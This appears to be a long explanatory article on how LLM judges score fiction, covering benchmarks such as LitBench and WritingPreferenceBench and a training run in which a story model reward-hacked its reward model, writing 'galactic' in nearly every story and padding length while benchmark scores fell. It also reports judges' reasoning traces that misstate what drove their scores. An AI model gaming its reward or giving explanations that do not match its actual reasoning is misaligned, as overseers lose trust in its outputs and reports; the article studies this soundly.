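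R1 produces a reasoning trace before its verdict, and in the traces for the best texts it often praised "precise vocabulary" and word choice. To test whether vocabulary also affected the scores, Moëll took passages by Morrison, Woolf, Gabriel García Márquez, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and made each one worse in six ways. R1 rated all the versions five times, and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Qwen, rated them once. The table gives the average number of points lost out of 10.

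| Change to the passage | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Rare words and imagery are the core of the ornate style, but removing them lowered scores the least. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered R1's score by about a seventh as much as breaking up the sentences did. QwQ's numbers are rough, because they come from a single run with one score missing, and all the changes together lowered its score less than a generic voice alone did. But the order at the top of the table is the same for both models.

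The effects also varied widely between writers, which the averages don't show. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4, while simpler sentences lowered Fitzgerald's by 6.2.

The gap between praise and scores matters whenever developers rely on a judge's written reasons. Developers who relied on R1's traces would have thought vocabulary counted for much more than it did. Moëll treats the traces as suggestive for this reason, and cites earlier research in which models gave plausible explanations that did not match what had influenced their answers.

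These results don't fit easily with a simple rule that language models reward fancy words. They don't contradict Heilig's results, however, because Moëll took good words out of well-made prose, while Heilig put strange words into very plain prose. A judge could give Morrison almost the same score whether she writes "spiteful" or "mean" and still score plain prose higher when "eschaton" is added.

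R1 may also have kept its scores high for famous texts because it recognised them. Its traces named the author or the work for four of the five literary openings, and a judge that recognises *Beloved* may give it a high mark even if a few adjectives have changed. Moëll tried to check this with new passages imitating the same five writers. These averaged 7.8, against 9.3 for the originals, but Moëll points out that the imitations are probably worse writing, so the gap doesn't measure recognition alone. The edits also differed in size, since simplifying the vocabulary meant replacing some of the words, while making the voice generic meant rewriting the passage.

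Moëll's finding about structure suggests another way to read Heilig's experiment. With every change applied at once, the opening of *Beloved* begins "The house was bad. It had bad feelings." This is very close to Heilig's plain text about a man in the rain, and R1 gave such versions low marks, as many people would. If GPT behaves similarly, Heilig's plain text starts from a low score for good reasons, and some of the rise could come from the nonsense version's longer, more complicated first sentence rather than its vocabulary. This is a conjecture, since Moëll tested no GPT models. Putting the plain words into the nonsense version's sentence structure would be an easy way to check it.

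### Did judges teach GPT-5 to write this way?

Heilig found in tests that GPT models rate ornate near-nonsense highly, at least in very short texts. The evidence that GPT-5 also writes such prose comes from reading its stories. The claim that it does so because OpenAI trained it against judges that favor such prose is an inference. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5 to write fiction or what scored the results. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes training in general terms and says that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer.

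The inference is reasonable, because training a policy with a judge that overrates a feature common in the policy's drafts tends to make that feature more common. But a model could both write this prose and rate it highly without such training, because the same parameters produce its stories and its ratings. If pretraining had taught a model to associate the word "literary" with rare words and startling images, it would use them when asked for literary fiction and rate them highly when asked to judge it. Ornate examples in supervised fine-tuning could have the same effect, and so could human raters who liked ornate prose.

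R1 also shows that a model's writing is a poor guide to how it judges writing. Nostalgebraist found R1's stories full of "eyeball kicks", or striking images, but in Moëll's tests R1 lowered its score by only about half a point when the imagery was removed.

Heilig told AFP that effects like this could pass from one version to the next as companies use models to judge other models. His tests found a preference for nonsense in several successive versions of GPT. Model judges could have passed it on, but successive versions are also likely to share much of their training data, which would preserve the preference even without model judges.

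OpenAI could do the most to settle the question by disclosing which judges scored fiction and examining saved copies of GPT-5 from different points in its training. The inference would gain support if nonsensical images were rare before reinforcement learning and became more common as the judge's scores rose. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one rewarded by the suspect judge and the other by human readers. People who didn't know which copy was which would then count the images they couldn't make sense of. If the count rose only in the copy trained against the judge, the judge would be the cause. Researchers outside OpenAI can run this comparison on an open model, which would show whether such judges can produce the style, but not whether they produced it in GPT-5.

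### Human blind spots

Shevlin agreed that nonsense can disrupt a model's judgement, but he doubted that people are very different. He told AFP that almost every form of intelligence will have biases and blind spots.

There is good evidence that people have biases when they judge art. *Technologies of Literature* discusses a November 2024 study in which non-expert readers scored poems on qualities such as creativity and atmosphere. They generally preferred AI-generated imitations of a few canonical poets to the poets' own work. Labels can also sway people. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites research in which listeners found the same piece of music less moving and less skilful when they believed a machine had composed it.

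Literary prizes may also go to nonsensical prose. The essay *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* complains of "literally nonsensical metaphors" in a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The essayist suspects that a language model wrote the story, which nobody has proved, and admits that people write this kind of prose too. If the complaint is fair, the story won despite those metaphors, whoever wrote it. Altman said that the story he posted in March 2025 was the first piece of AI writing that had really struck him.

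None of this shows that people share the weakness Heilig found in GPT models, which is failing to mark down text that has no meaning. Preferring accessible imitations of great poets is a matter of taste, and prejudice against machine-made music is a reaction to the label. Giving human readers Heilig's sentences, with the same instructions and ten-point scale, would test for the same weakness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to such a comparison by showing the same pairs to people and automated judges. How far they agreed depended on the feature. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. On jargon, the feature closest to Heilig's vocabulary, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs.

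## How automated judges compare with human readers of stories

Two benchmarks test automated judges on stories and other creative writing by counting how often a judge picks the text that people preferred. The results range from 42 per cent, which is worse than chance, to 82 per cent, depending on the judge, the kind of writing, and whose preferences count as correct.

### Votes on Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas, others write stories in response, and readers upvote the ones they like. The votes provide many human preferences at almost no cost, but raw vote counts reflect more than the writing. For example, a story posted early has more time to collect votes.

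To deal with this, the researchers paired two stories only if the one with more votes had appeared later. They also excluded stories with fewer than ten upvotes, very short and very long stories, and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25 per cent.

The longer story still won in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so a judge could have been right that often by always picking the longer one. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

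These steps made a clear difference. A small reward model trained without the rule about posting times scored only 65 per cent on the test pairs. A model trained with that rule but without the balancing for length scored 70 per cent, though it usually chose the longer story. Both models were trained on far more pairs than the final set contains.

The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with the Reddit voters.

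| Judge | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on LitBench (8 billion parameters) | 78 |
| LLM judge fine-tuned on LitBench, verdict only | 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73 |
| LLM judge fine-tuned on LitBench, reasoning before its verdict | 72 |
| DeepSeek R1, prompted | 71 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58 |

Training on the forum's votes gave a small model an advantage over much larger ones, though the prompted judges all date from 2025 or earlier. The trained models may have partly learned the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, social dynamics and an author's reputation can affect votes.

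A simple formula based on 32 features of the stories predicted 61 per cent of the voters' choices. Stories with characters' inner thoughts, witty dialogue or jokes about storytelling tended to win, while those with long passages of world-building or vivid descriptions of pain or death tended to lose. The researchers also read 50 pairs themselves and found that winners often had a twist or a good joke, and that some losers were hard to finish because of confusing plots or "strange diction". They didn't measure ornament directly, but nothing in these results suggests that the voters were rewarding it.

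Prompted judges were right more often, by about 15 percentage points, when their written explanations discussed the plot. Most other properties of the explanations made little difference.

### A check on new stories

LitBench consists of stories by people, but a judge used in training has to rank stories by a model. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and scored them with the trained reward model. They showed the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt to 46 crowd workers, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair. The workers chose the high-scoring story 56.4 per cent of the time. In the preprint, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) reported 57 per cent for the high-scoring story and 41 per cent for the low-scoring one, and added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

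The 56 per cent is not directly comparable with the 78 per cent on the main test, because it is a share of individual readers' choices, while the main test measures how often the model picked the story that won a vote among many readers. With the same 56 per cent, the model could have matched the majority on every pair, if readers had split 56 to 44 for its choice each time, or on little more than half the pairs, if readers had been unanimous each time.

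The result is still weak for a comparison between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked of 64 stories, where the difference in score should be close to its largest. Individual readers preferred the lowest-ranked story more than 40 per cent of the time. The reward model's reliability on machine-written stories is important because researchers have since trained a story model on its scores.

### Removing more of the easy cues

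*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. It covers eight genres, including fiction, poetry, scripts, advertising and practical documents. Twenty language models wrote all the texts, so a judge can't succeed by telling human writing from machine writing.

An automatic screen removed the roughly 15 per cent of texts that had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or that ignored the prompt. Trained annotators then graded each remaining text from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the grades differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

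An automated judge can detect bad grammar, factual mistakes and extra length without literary taste. When the stories being compared don't differ in these ways, its verdict has to depend on the qualities the annotators were grading, such as originality, style and emotional effect, or on surface features the researchers did not match, such as ornament, density of metaphor and formatting.

Most judges did badly. Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7 per cent across the two languages, and 14 prompted LLM judges averaged 53.9. The best result was 81.8 per cent in English, from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which Ying and colleagues call a generative reward model. It is a small model fine-tuned to reason about two texts before choosing one. The best prompted judge in English, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, reached 68.7 per cent. In Chinese, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.3 per cent, according to the results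 table, and the best prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 62.7.

Ying and colleagues attribute this model's 13-point lead over the best prompted judge in English to task-specific training. They attribute its 29-point lead over the average of the ordinary reward models to explicit reasoning. However, two other models from the same family also reason before judging, and reached only 57 and 63 per cent in English. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, reached 48 per cent. On LitBench, adding reasoning made a fine-tuned judge worse. Reasoning alone therefore does not explain this model's success, which probably owes something to how its developers trained it.

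The texts were also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. A judge that favours longer texts could score higher as a result, and Ying and colleagues do not report how well always picking the longer text would do. The average for the ordinary reward models is also slightly uncertain, because two of them have identical English results in all but one genre, which looks like a copying error.

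Part of the disagreement may come from the annotators' instructions. Annotators had to consider whether a text sacrificed fluency to "overly ornate or complex sentences", and their guidelines gave the word "quantum" in a non-scientific text as an example of inappropriate technical vocabulary. A judge that rewards ornate prose and technical words would often disagree with people trained to mark them down.

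### What an accuracy of 50 per cent means

Each pair contains two texts, so guessing at random over 1,200 pairs would usually score between 47 and 53 per cent. The 48 per cent that o3 scored in English is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while Claude 4 Opus's 61 per cent is well above it. Ying and colleagues describe the prompted judges as no better than chance on average, but that average combines several judges that have some ability with several that have none.

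A judge with 50 per cent accuracy can still have a consistent bias. Suppose a judge always picks the more ornate text, and readers prefer the ornate text in exactly half the pairs. The judge scores 50 per cent, the same as random choice would on average. But training a model on this judge's choices makes its prose steadily more ornate, whereas random choices would push it in no consistent direction.

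A judge that scores well below 50 per cent is responding to something that people also noticed, but with the opposite preference. In WritingPreferenceBench, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50 per cent on English scripts, and three of them scored 17.4 per cent. The percentages suggest that there were only 23 script pairs, so 17.4 per cent means four right answers. Random guessing would do that badly about once in 770 attempts. The judges seem to have all liked something in the scripts that the annotators disliked, but the benchmark doesn't identify it.

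A fairly good score can also conceal a serious bias. In the toy model of drafts with quality Q and ornament S, the chance that a judge picks the higher-quality draft of two is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and quality. For the judge that scores Q + S, ρ is 0.447 and the accuracy is 65 per cent, which is better than several prompted judges managed on LitBench. Yet choosing the best of 16 drafts with this judge left readers worse off than taking a single draft. If the judge counts ornament at half weight, its accuracy rises to 75 per cent, and readers end up slightly better off than with a single draft (−0.5 against −0.8). An accuracy figure doesn't show which side of that line a real judge is on, because that depends on what its errors have in common.

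The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that LLM ratings agree closely with human ratings when ranking whole story-writing systems, but only moderately to weakly on single stories. Ranking a system averages over many stories, which removes much of the random error. Reinforcement learning uses each story's score separately, so it relies on the less reliable judgements.

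### A judge that prefers machine-written stories

Neither benchmark has judges compare human writing with machine writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports this comparison for 200 short stories. Human writers on r/WritingPrompts wrote half of them, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half in response to different prompts from the same forum.

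The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, in a separate run for each quality so that one score couldn't influence the next. On the same scale, 115 volunteers rated the same stories. Authorship was hidden from both the judge and the volunteers. The table gives the average scores for seven of the qualities.

| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
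|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The judge scored the machine-written stories higher on all 11 qualities, and every difference was statistically significant. People also scored them higher on ten of the 11, but only the differences for authenticity and elaboration were significant. The exception was surprise, where people, if anything, scored the machine's stories lower. Overall, the judge's scores favored the machine's stories more consistently than people's did, but mostly in the same direction.

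Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it is better described as a preference for machine prose in general. It could also be partly a preference for clean text. Stories by Reddit users vary a lot in polish, and it is reasonable for a judge's scores to reflect that.

The judge gave every machine-written story a 5 for creativity, and these perfect scores may be a bigger problem for training than the preference. If all the drafts in a GRPO group get the same score, each has zero advantage and the policy learns nothing from them. A judge used this way would need a finer scale or pairwise comparisons.

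Tutone and colleagues also found that when people rated a story as creative, they tended to rate it as novel, original and surprising too. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to elaboration (rich detail and vivid description) and unrelated to surprise. Of the 11 qualities scored, elaboration is probably the easiest to rate from the surface of a text. This supports the idea that the judge relies on surface features, although a correlation between two sets of scores can't prove it.

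The human ratings have some weaknesses. Each story received only about two ratings, so its average is noisy, and even an excellent judge would have agreed with it only loosely. The volunteers could read the stories in English or Italian, and over 90 per cent of them were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so volunteers who read in Italian read machine prose in both halves of the experiment. This may have hidden differences in style that readers of the original English would have noticed.

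### Do people like these features too?

If people also enjoy machine-written stories, an automated judge that scores those stories' features highly may not be making an error. The best-known evidence that people enjoy them comes from experiments led by Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told participants whether a person or a machine had written the story, sometimes falsely.

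Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that readers found the ChatGPT stories more absorbing and of higher quality. They also gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human, regardless of who had written them. In a follow-up test, participants read one human-written story and one ChatGPT story, and did about as well as chance at telling which was which. Those who said they were familiar with AI systems did noticeably better.

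Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes research that also found a labelling effect. People judged writing more harshly if they believed AI had produced it, and this was hard to change. Not everyone would call this a bias. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* points to a long tradition in literary studies that holds that a work's meaning depends partly on who readers think wrote it, and why.

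Weisberg's experiments are good evidence that many readers don't object to ChatGPT's fiction. But they used only six stories, and three different human stories might have won. The large number of readers makes the ratings of those six stories precise, but it doesn't show much about human and machine fiction in general.

The experiments also don't show which features people liked. Readers may have enjoyed a clear plot and a tidy ending, and tolerated the similes. To find out whether readers like the similes, researchers would have to vary the number of similes while keeping the story the same, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon in factual answers.

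People can also like a feature in moderation without wanting more of it, as with ornament in the toy model. So evidence that people like today's machine-written fiction doesn't show that they would like fiction from a model trained for another thousand steps in the same direction.

### One story and many stories

Each participant in Weisberg's main experiment read a single story, and ratings collected this way can't detect images that repeat across stories. An editor who reads thirty submissions in which grief hums like a machine will probably be tired of the image, even though someone who read any one of them alone might find it striking.

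Automated judges usually have the same limitation. They score one story or one pair at a time, so their scores don't reflect whether the last fifty stories ended with the same quiet moment at a window. A training run can therefore make all of a policy's stories more alike without lowering any single score. Readers familiar with AI did better in Weisberg's follow-up test, which may be because people learn these patterns by seeing them repeatedly, although the test wasn't designed to check this.

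### Expert readers

Professional writers have read a lot of machine-written fiction closely and tend to be more critical of it. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool developed with writers, summarises their complaints in earlier research as repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralising endings. A critical reader could easily miss these faults in one short story but find them obvious after reading ten.

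Experts don't reject all machine-written prose, however. *Fabula* also describes a 2025 experiment in which models fine-tuned on the work of particular authors wrote short passages in those authors' styles. Judges with master's-level training in creative writing read the passages without knowing their source and considered the imitations successful. The complaints may therefore apply more to models' default style than to what they can write.

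There is also some evidence that a judge trained on popular taste doesn't predict expert taste. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model, which matched Reddit voters' preferences 78 per cent of the time, on five existing benchmarks of writing quality. These benchmarks consist largely of machine-written text, much of it edited and labelled by experts. The model scored 67 per cent on one and between 47 and 54 per cent on the other four. Experts may value different things from Reddit voters, or the model may be unable to distinguish between machine-written drafts. Either would be a problem for anyone using it to train another model to write.

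### The Commonwealth prize dispute

In 2026, readers online alleged that three of the five winning entries in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which is judged by expert readers, were AI-generated, according to Digital Trends. A detection tool's results supported the allegation, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

Detectors estimate how closely a text resembles known machine writing, and some human writing resembles it too. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of machine-written stories and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If machines wrote 100 of 1,000 stories, it will flag 90 of those and 45 of the 900 by people, so a third of the flagged stories will be human work. That share rises when machine-written stories are rarer. The readers and the detector may also have reacted to the same features of the prose, which would make their agreement weaker evidence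 than two independent findings.

The dispute is relevant to expert taste whether a model or people wrote the stories. If a model wrote them, a panel of literary judges ranked its work above entries by people. If people wrote them, human authors are already winning prizes with prose that seems machine-made to many readers. In either case, the features that made readers suspicious did not stop the panel from choosing the stories. The panel may have admired those features or chosen the stories for other reasons.

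### Typicality bias

People's preferences can also reach automated judges through the labels used to train them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) calls annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text "typicality bias". According to the summary in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), the paper argues that this bias in human preference data is partly why trained models write in a narrower range of ways.

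When an annotator compares two equally good stories, they lean slightly towards the one that feels more familiar. A reward model trained on many such preferences tends to score familiar text higher, and a policy trained on those scores then writes more of the kind of text that was already common.

The formula for the KL penalty shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that a judge scores a text x as Q(x) + α log P₀(x), where Q is quality, P₀ is the probability of the text under the starting policy, and α is the strength of the bias. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to

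P₀(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(Q(x)/β).

Without the bias, training preserves the ratio between two equally good endings. If the starting policy produces the first ending three times as often as the second, so does the trained policy. With the bias, and with α equal to β, the exponent is 2, so the first ending becomes nine times as common as the second even though it is no better. A weaker KL penalty strengthens this effect.

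Direct evidence that people prefer predictable stories is limited. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, human ratings fell slightly as stories became harder for a language model to predict. The correlation was −0.23 for effectiveness and weaker for most other qualities. But a story can be hard to predict because it is original or because it makes no sense, and readers have good reason to give nonsensical stories lower ratings.

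Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They couldn't do it reliably. When they made the model's choice of words more random, its stories became less predictable, but some were incoherent. One describes a river that hasn't existed for centuries, although the map in the story shows it. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them. The pairs were too few and too uneven in quality to show whether readers like predictability for its own sake.

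### Does training give judges the same taste?

Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment tested whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing when judging. They used two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. Every copy wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

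Training made the models' stories more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per token, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24 to 25 per cent less surprising. But when the judges were asked which story was better, the estimated growth in preference for the more predictable one was under one percentage point for every trained judge. With only ten prompts, the experiment can't exclude growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

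The result is evidence against the simple explanation that a model rates highly whatever it has learned to write. Bias could still come from human labels, because the judges were general models answering a question, and a reward model trained directly on annotators' choices could pick up the annotators' bias. Larger models might also behave differently.

Training did make the judges give more weight to length when they were asked which story was more creative. Nik Khah and Bahreini also checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. Both base models could. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled version as more creative 87 per cent of the time, but when asked which was better, it chose the real story 88 per cent of the time. It seems to have treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Developers who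 ask a small judge about creativity may therefore be rewarding something else, such as unusualness.

Scrambled text and the literary nonsense that GPT models rated highly are both about as atypical as text can get. Typicality bias would lower their scores, so it can't explain why judges tolerate nonsense. It better explains sameness, such as stock characters and endings that recur from story to story. But a dramatic style can also be familiar. When Nik Khah and Bahreini told Zephyr to write stories that it would consider improbable, it produced apocalypses and hidden rooms, and these stories were, if anything, slightly more predictable than its usual ones.

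## A story model trained for 200 steps on a human-preference reward model

The reward model that Fein and colleagues built from Reddit votes agreed with the voters on 78 per cent of new story pairs. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used it to train a model to write stories. The story model's reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but its score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell. By the end, almost every story it wrote contained the word "galactic".

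### The training run

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already gone through post-training. At each step it wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, so the run produced 102,400 stories, 16 times as many as the run by Rajendhran and colleagues. The prompts came from the 12,414 in LitBench's training data. The run needed only 6,400, so the policy may never have trained on the same prompt twice, and repeated exposure to a few prompts is unlikely to explain what went wrong.

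The reward was only the reward model's score, with no limit on length and no separate check that the text made sense.

Baldo and colleagues used the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which keeps it from magnifying small differences in score. They also included a KL term to limit how far the policy moved. Both choices should have made it harder for a slight preference in the reward model to dominate the policy's writing, but they did not prevent it.

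Readers had agreed only weakly with the reward model's ranking of machine-written stories, so there was already some reason to doubt it. In this run, it ranked such stories at every step.

### How EQ-Bench scores a story

To find out whether the stories were improving, Baldo and colleagues tested saved copies of the policy on EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a public benchmark with 32 prompts. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) describes the prompts as designed to challenge models in areas such as humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual perspectives. They are much more detailed than a typical Reddit prompt. Sui, Zhu and colleagues, who also tested the benchmark, report in *Spoiler Alert* (2026) that one prompt asks for a noir romance at Coney Island in 1937.

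The model under test writes three stories for each prompt, 96 in all. An LLM judge marks each story from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria: 13 good qualities, such as emotional complexity, and 9 faults, such as meandering. The benchmark inverts the marks for faults, so a 5 for meandering counts as 15. It then averages all the marks and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100.

Because all the criteria count equally, one serious fault has little effect on a story's score. If the mark on one criterion drops from 15 to 5 while the others stay the same, the score falls by only 2.3 points out of 100.

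The score also depends on which model is the judge. The benchmark's usual judge is Claude Sonnet 4, but Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2, a large open model, and *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7. A score of 58 from one judge can't be compared with a score of 80 from another, so the results below are useful only for comparing versions of the same policy.

### A rising reward and a falling benchmark

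The policy's score peaked at 58.9, averaged 56.0 over the last 50 steps, and was 54.8 at step 200, while the reward model's score was still rising. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with their gold judge.

A fall of 4.1 points is less than one mark out of 20 on the average criterion, which is a moderate decline. The best score is also slightly inflated, because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. Baldo and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. In tests by Sui and colleagues, which used a different judge and 32 stories per model, the margins for three leading models were 1.2 to 1.7 points either way. With the 96 stories used here, the margins should be somewhat smaller, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

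### One word in almost every story

Baldo and colleagues also ran saved copies of the policy on 971 held-out LitBench prompts. Near the end of training, almost all the stories contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. This is the paper's firmest evidence that something had gone wrong, because counting a word doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

The reward model scores one story at a time, so it could not have detected the repetition. GRPO also makes such repetition hard to reverse. Suppose 4 of the 16 stories for a prompt initially take place in space and score slightly above the group's mean. Training makes such stories more common, and similar small gains on other prompts add to the effect. Once all 16 stories contain the word "galactic", it no longer affects how they rank. Even a reward model that subtracted five points for the word would subtract them from every story, leaving all the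 advantages unchanged.

The paper doesn't explain why training led the policy to use this word so often. The reward model may have learned to score stories about humans meeting a galactic council highly because they are common on r/WritingPrompts, but this is a guess. It is also unclear how much using the word contributed to the lower benchmark score, because the count used Reddit prompts and the paper doesn't report whether the word also appeared in the benchmark stories.

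### Longer stories and grander stakes

The most detailed descriptions of the stories come from a second run with the same starting model, prompts and reward model. During this run, another language model read samples of the stories and described faults it found in high-scoring ones. The reward then penalised those faults. The descriptions therefore apply most directly to the second run, though the first description was written at step 10, when neither run's policy had been penalised.

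That first description is of dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles, as when one character says "I want to die" and another answers "You are dead." By step 25, the stories had grown to well over 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues. A description from step 45 mentions stories of more than 2,500 words. Some stories continued for several paragraphs after the plot ended, repeating the theme and closing on a poetic line.

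The stakes grew too. In one story, a sheep turned out to be the only thing preventing a continent's destruction. Villains gave up their beliefs after a short speech, sometimes in tears. In other stories, the hero founded a movement that transformed society over several decades, and the narrative read like a list of its milestones. A description from step 180 covers stories in which every revelation prompts a question that leads to another revelation.

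Some of these faults look like exaggerations of things the Reddit voters liked. Fein and colleagues noticed that winning stories often had a twist. Most human stories probably contain one or two twists, so a reward model that learned this preference from them would have had few examples showing that six are too many. This doesn't explain every fault. The voters tended to reject stories with long passages of world-building, yet some of the policy's stories invented whole social systems, including one about toothpaste, to illustrate a lesson about emotions.

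The growth in length is more surprising, because Fein and colleagues had balanced their pairs for length and left out very long stories. Balancing removes the overall link between length and winning, but a reward model can still score a story higher for an extra twist or a moving epilogue, which make the story longer. Once the stories were longer than those in the training pairs, the reward model was scoring a kind of text it hadn't been trained on.

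Some high-scoring stories also had stray Chinese characters or broken words in the middle of English sentences. This shows only that such errors didn't prevent a high score, not that they raised it. Stories that people post and others upvote rarely contain such errors, so the reward model had little chance to learn to penalize them.

### The forum's name in the reasoning

The policy wrote a passage of reasoning before each story. During training without penalties, the share of these passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, rose from 1 per cent to 59 per cent. The reward model scored only the finished stories, so it never rewarded these mentions directly.

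Training can still make a phrase in the reasoning more common simply because the phrase often comes before a high-scoring story. The policy generates its reasoning and story as one sequence, and GRPO gives every token in that sequence the same advantage.

Naming the forum in its reasoning may also help the policy earn a higher score. If the policy identifies the forum, it can write what that forum's readers like, and the reward model learned its scores from those readers' votes. Baldo and colleagues point out that the model writes its response with the reasoning in context, so patterns could pass between the two. Their results don't show whether naming the forum raises the score. Researchers could test this by deleting the forum's name from the reasoning, having the policy write the story again and checking whether the reward drops.

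Whether the forum's name affects the story matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to check what a model is doing. If it does, the reasoning gives a useful hint about how the policy earns its reward. But the name may just be a phrase that spread along with high scores, in which case the reasoning has become more repetitive without explaining anything.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model as the main source of reward but subtracts points for faults discovered during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 stories from the previous batch, two from each of 16 prompts, along with the reward model's scores and a label showing whether each story scored above or below its group's mean.

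It is told to look for faults only in the higher-scoring stories, since training already discourages the lower-scoring ones. It describes each fault in a sentence or two, precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single story. A proposed penalty is kept only if GLM finds the fault in stories for at least two prompts. A second check discards any penalty that overlaps with an existing one, and each round adds at most one penalty to the list.

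A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new story against the whole list and answers yes or no for each penalty. The reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

The system drops a penalty from the list if none of the stories sampled in a step triggers it. GLM can propose it again later, as it did with the penalty for excessive length, which entered at step 25 and returned at step 45. The story run produced 15 different penalties.

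The table compares the two runs. The first three columns of numbers are EQ-Bench scores, and the last is the reward model's average score over the final 50 steps.

| Run | Best | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policy trained with penalties finished 5.7 points ahead. That comparison favors the penalties, because a developer watching the benchmark could have stopped the first run at its best score of 58.9. Compared with that score, the second run was 3.2 points higher at its best and 1.6 points higher at step 200. The second run also declined after its peak, but by 1.6 points instead of 4.1.

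The reward model's score was lower with penalties because training no longer maximised that score alone. Suppose one story gets 12.0 from the reward model and triggers two penalties, while another gets 11.4 and triggers none. Training would favour the first story without the penalties, but they reduce its total to 11.0, so training favours the second.

Over many steps, this produced a gap of 1.26 in reward-model score between the two runs. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would give a typical story from the first run a 78 per cent chance of beating a typical one from the second, but the benchmark's judge preferred the second run's stories.

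A fault can still increase the total reward after a half-point penalty. If a third epilogue adds 0.8 to the reward model's score and triggers one penalty, the policy gains 0.3 by writing it.

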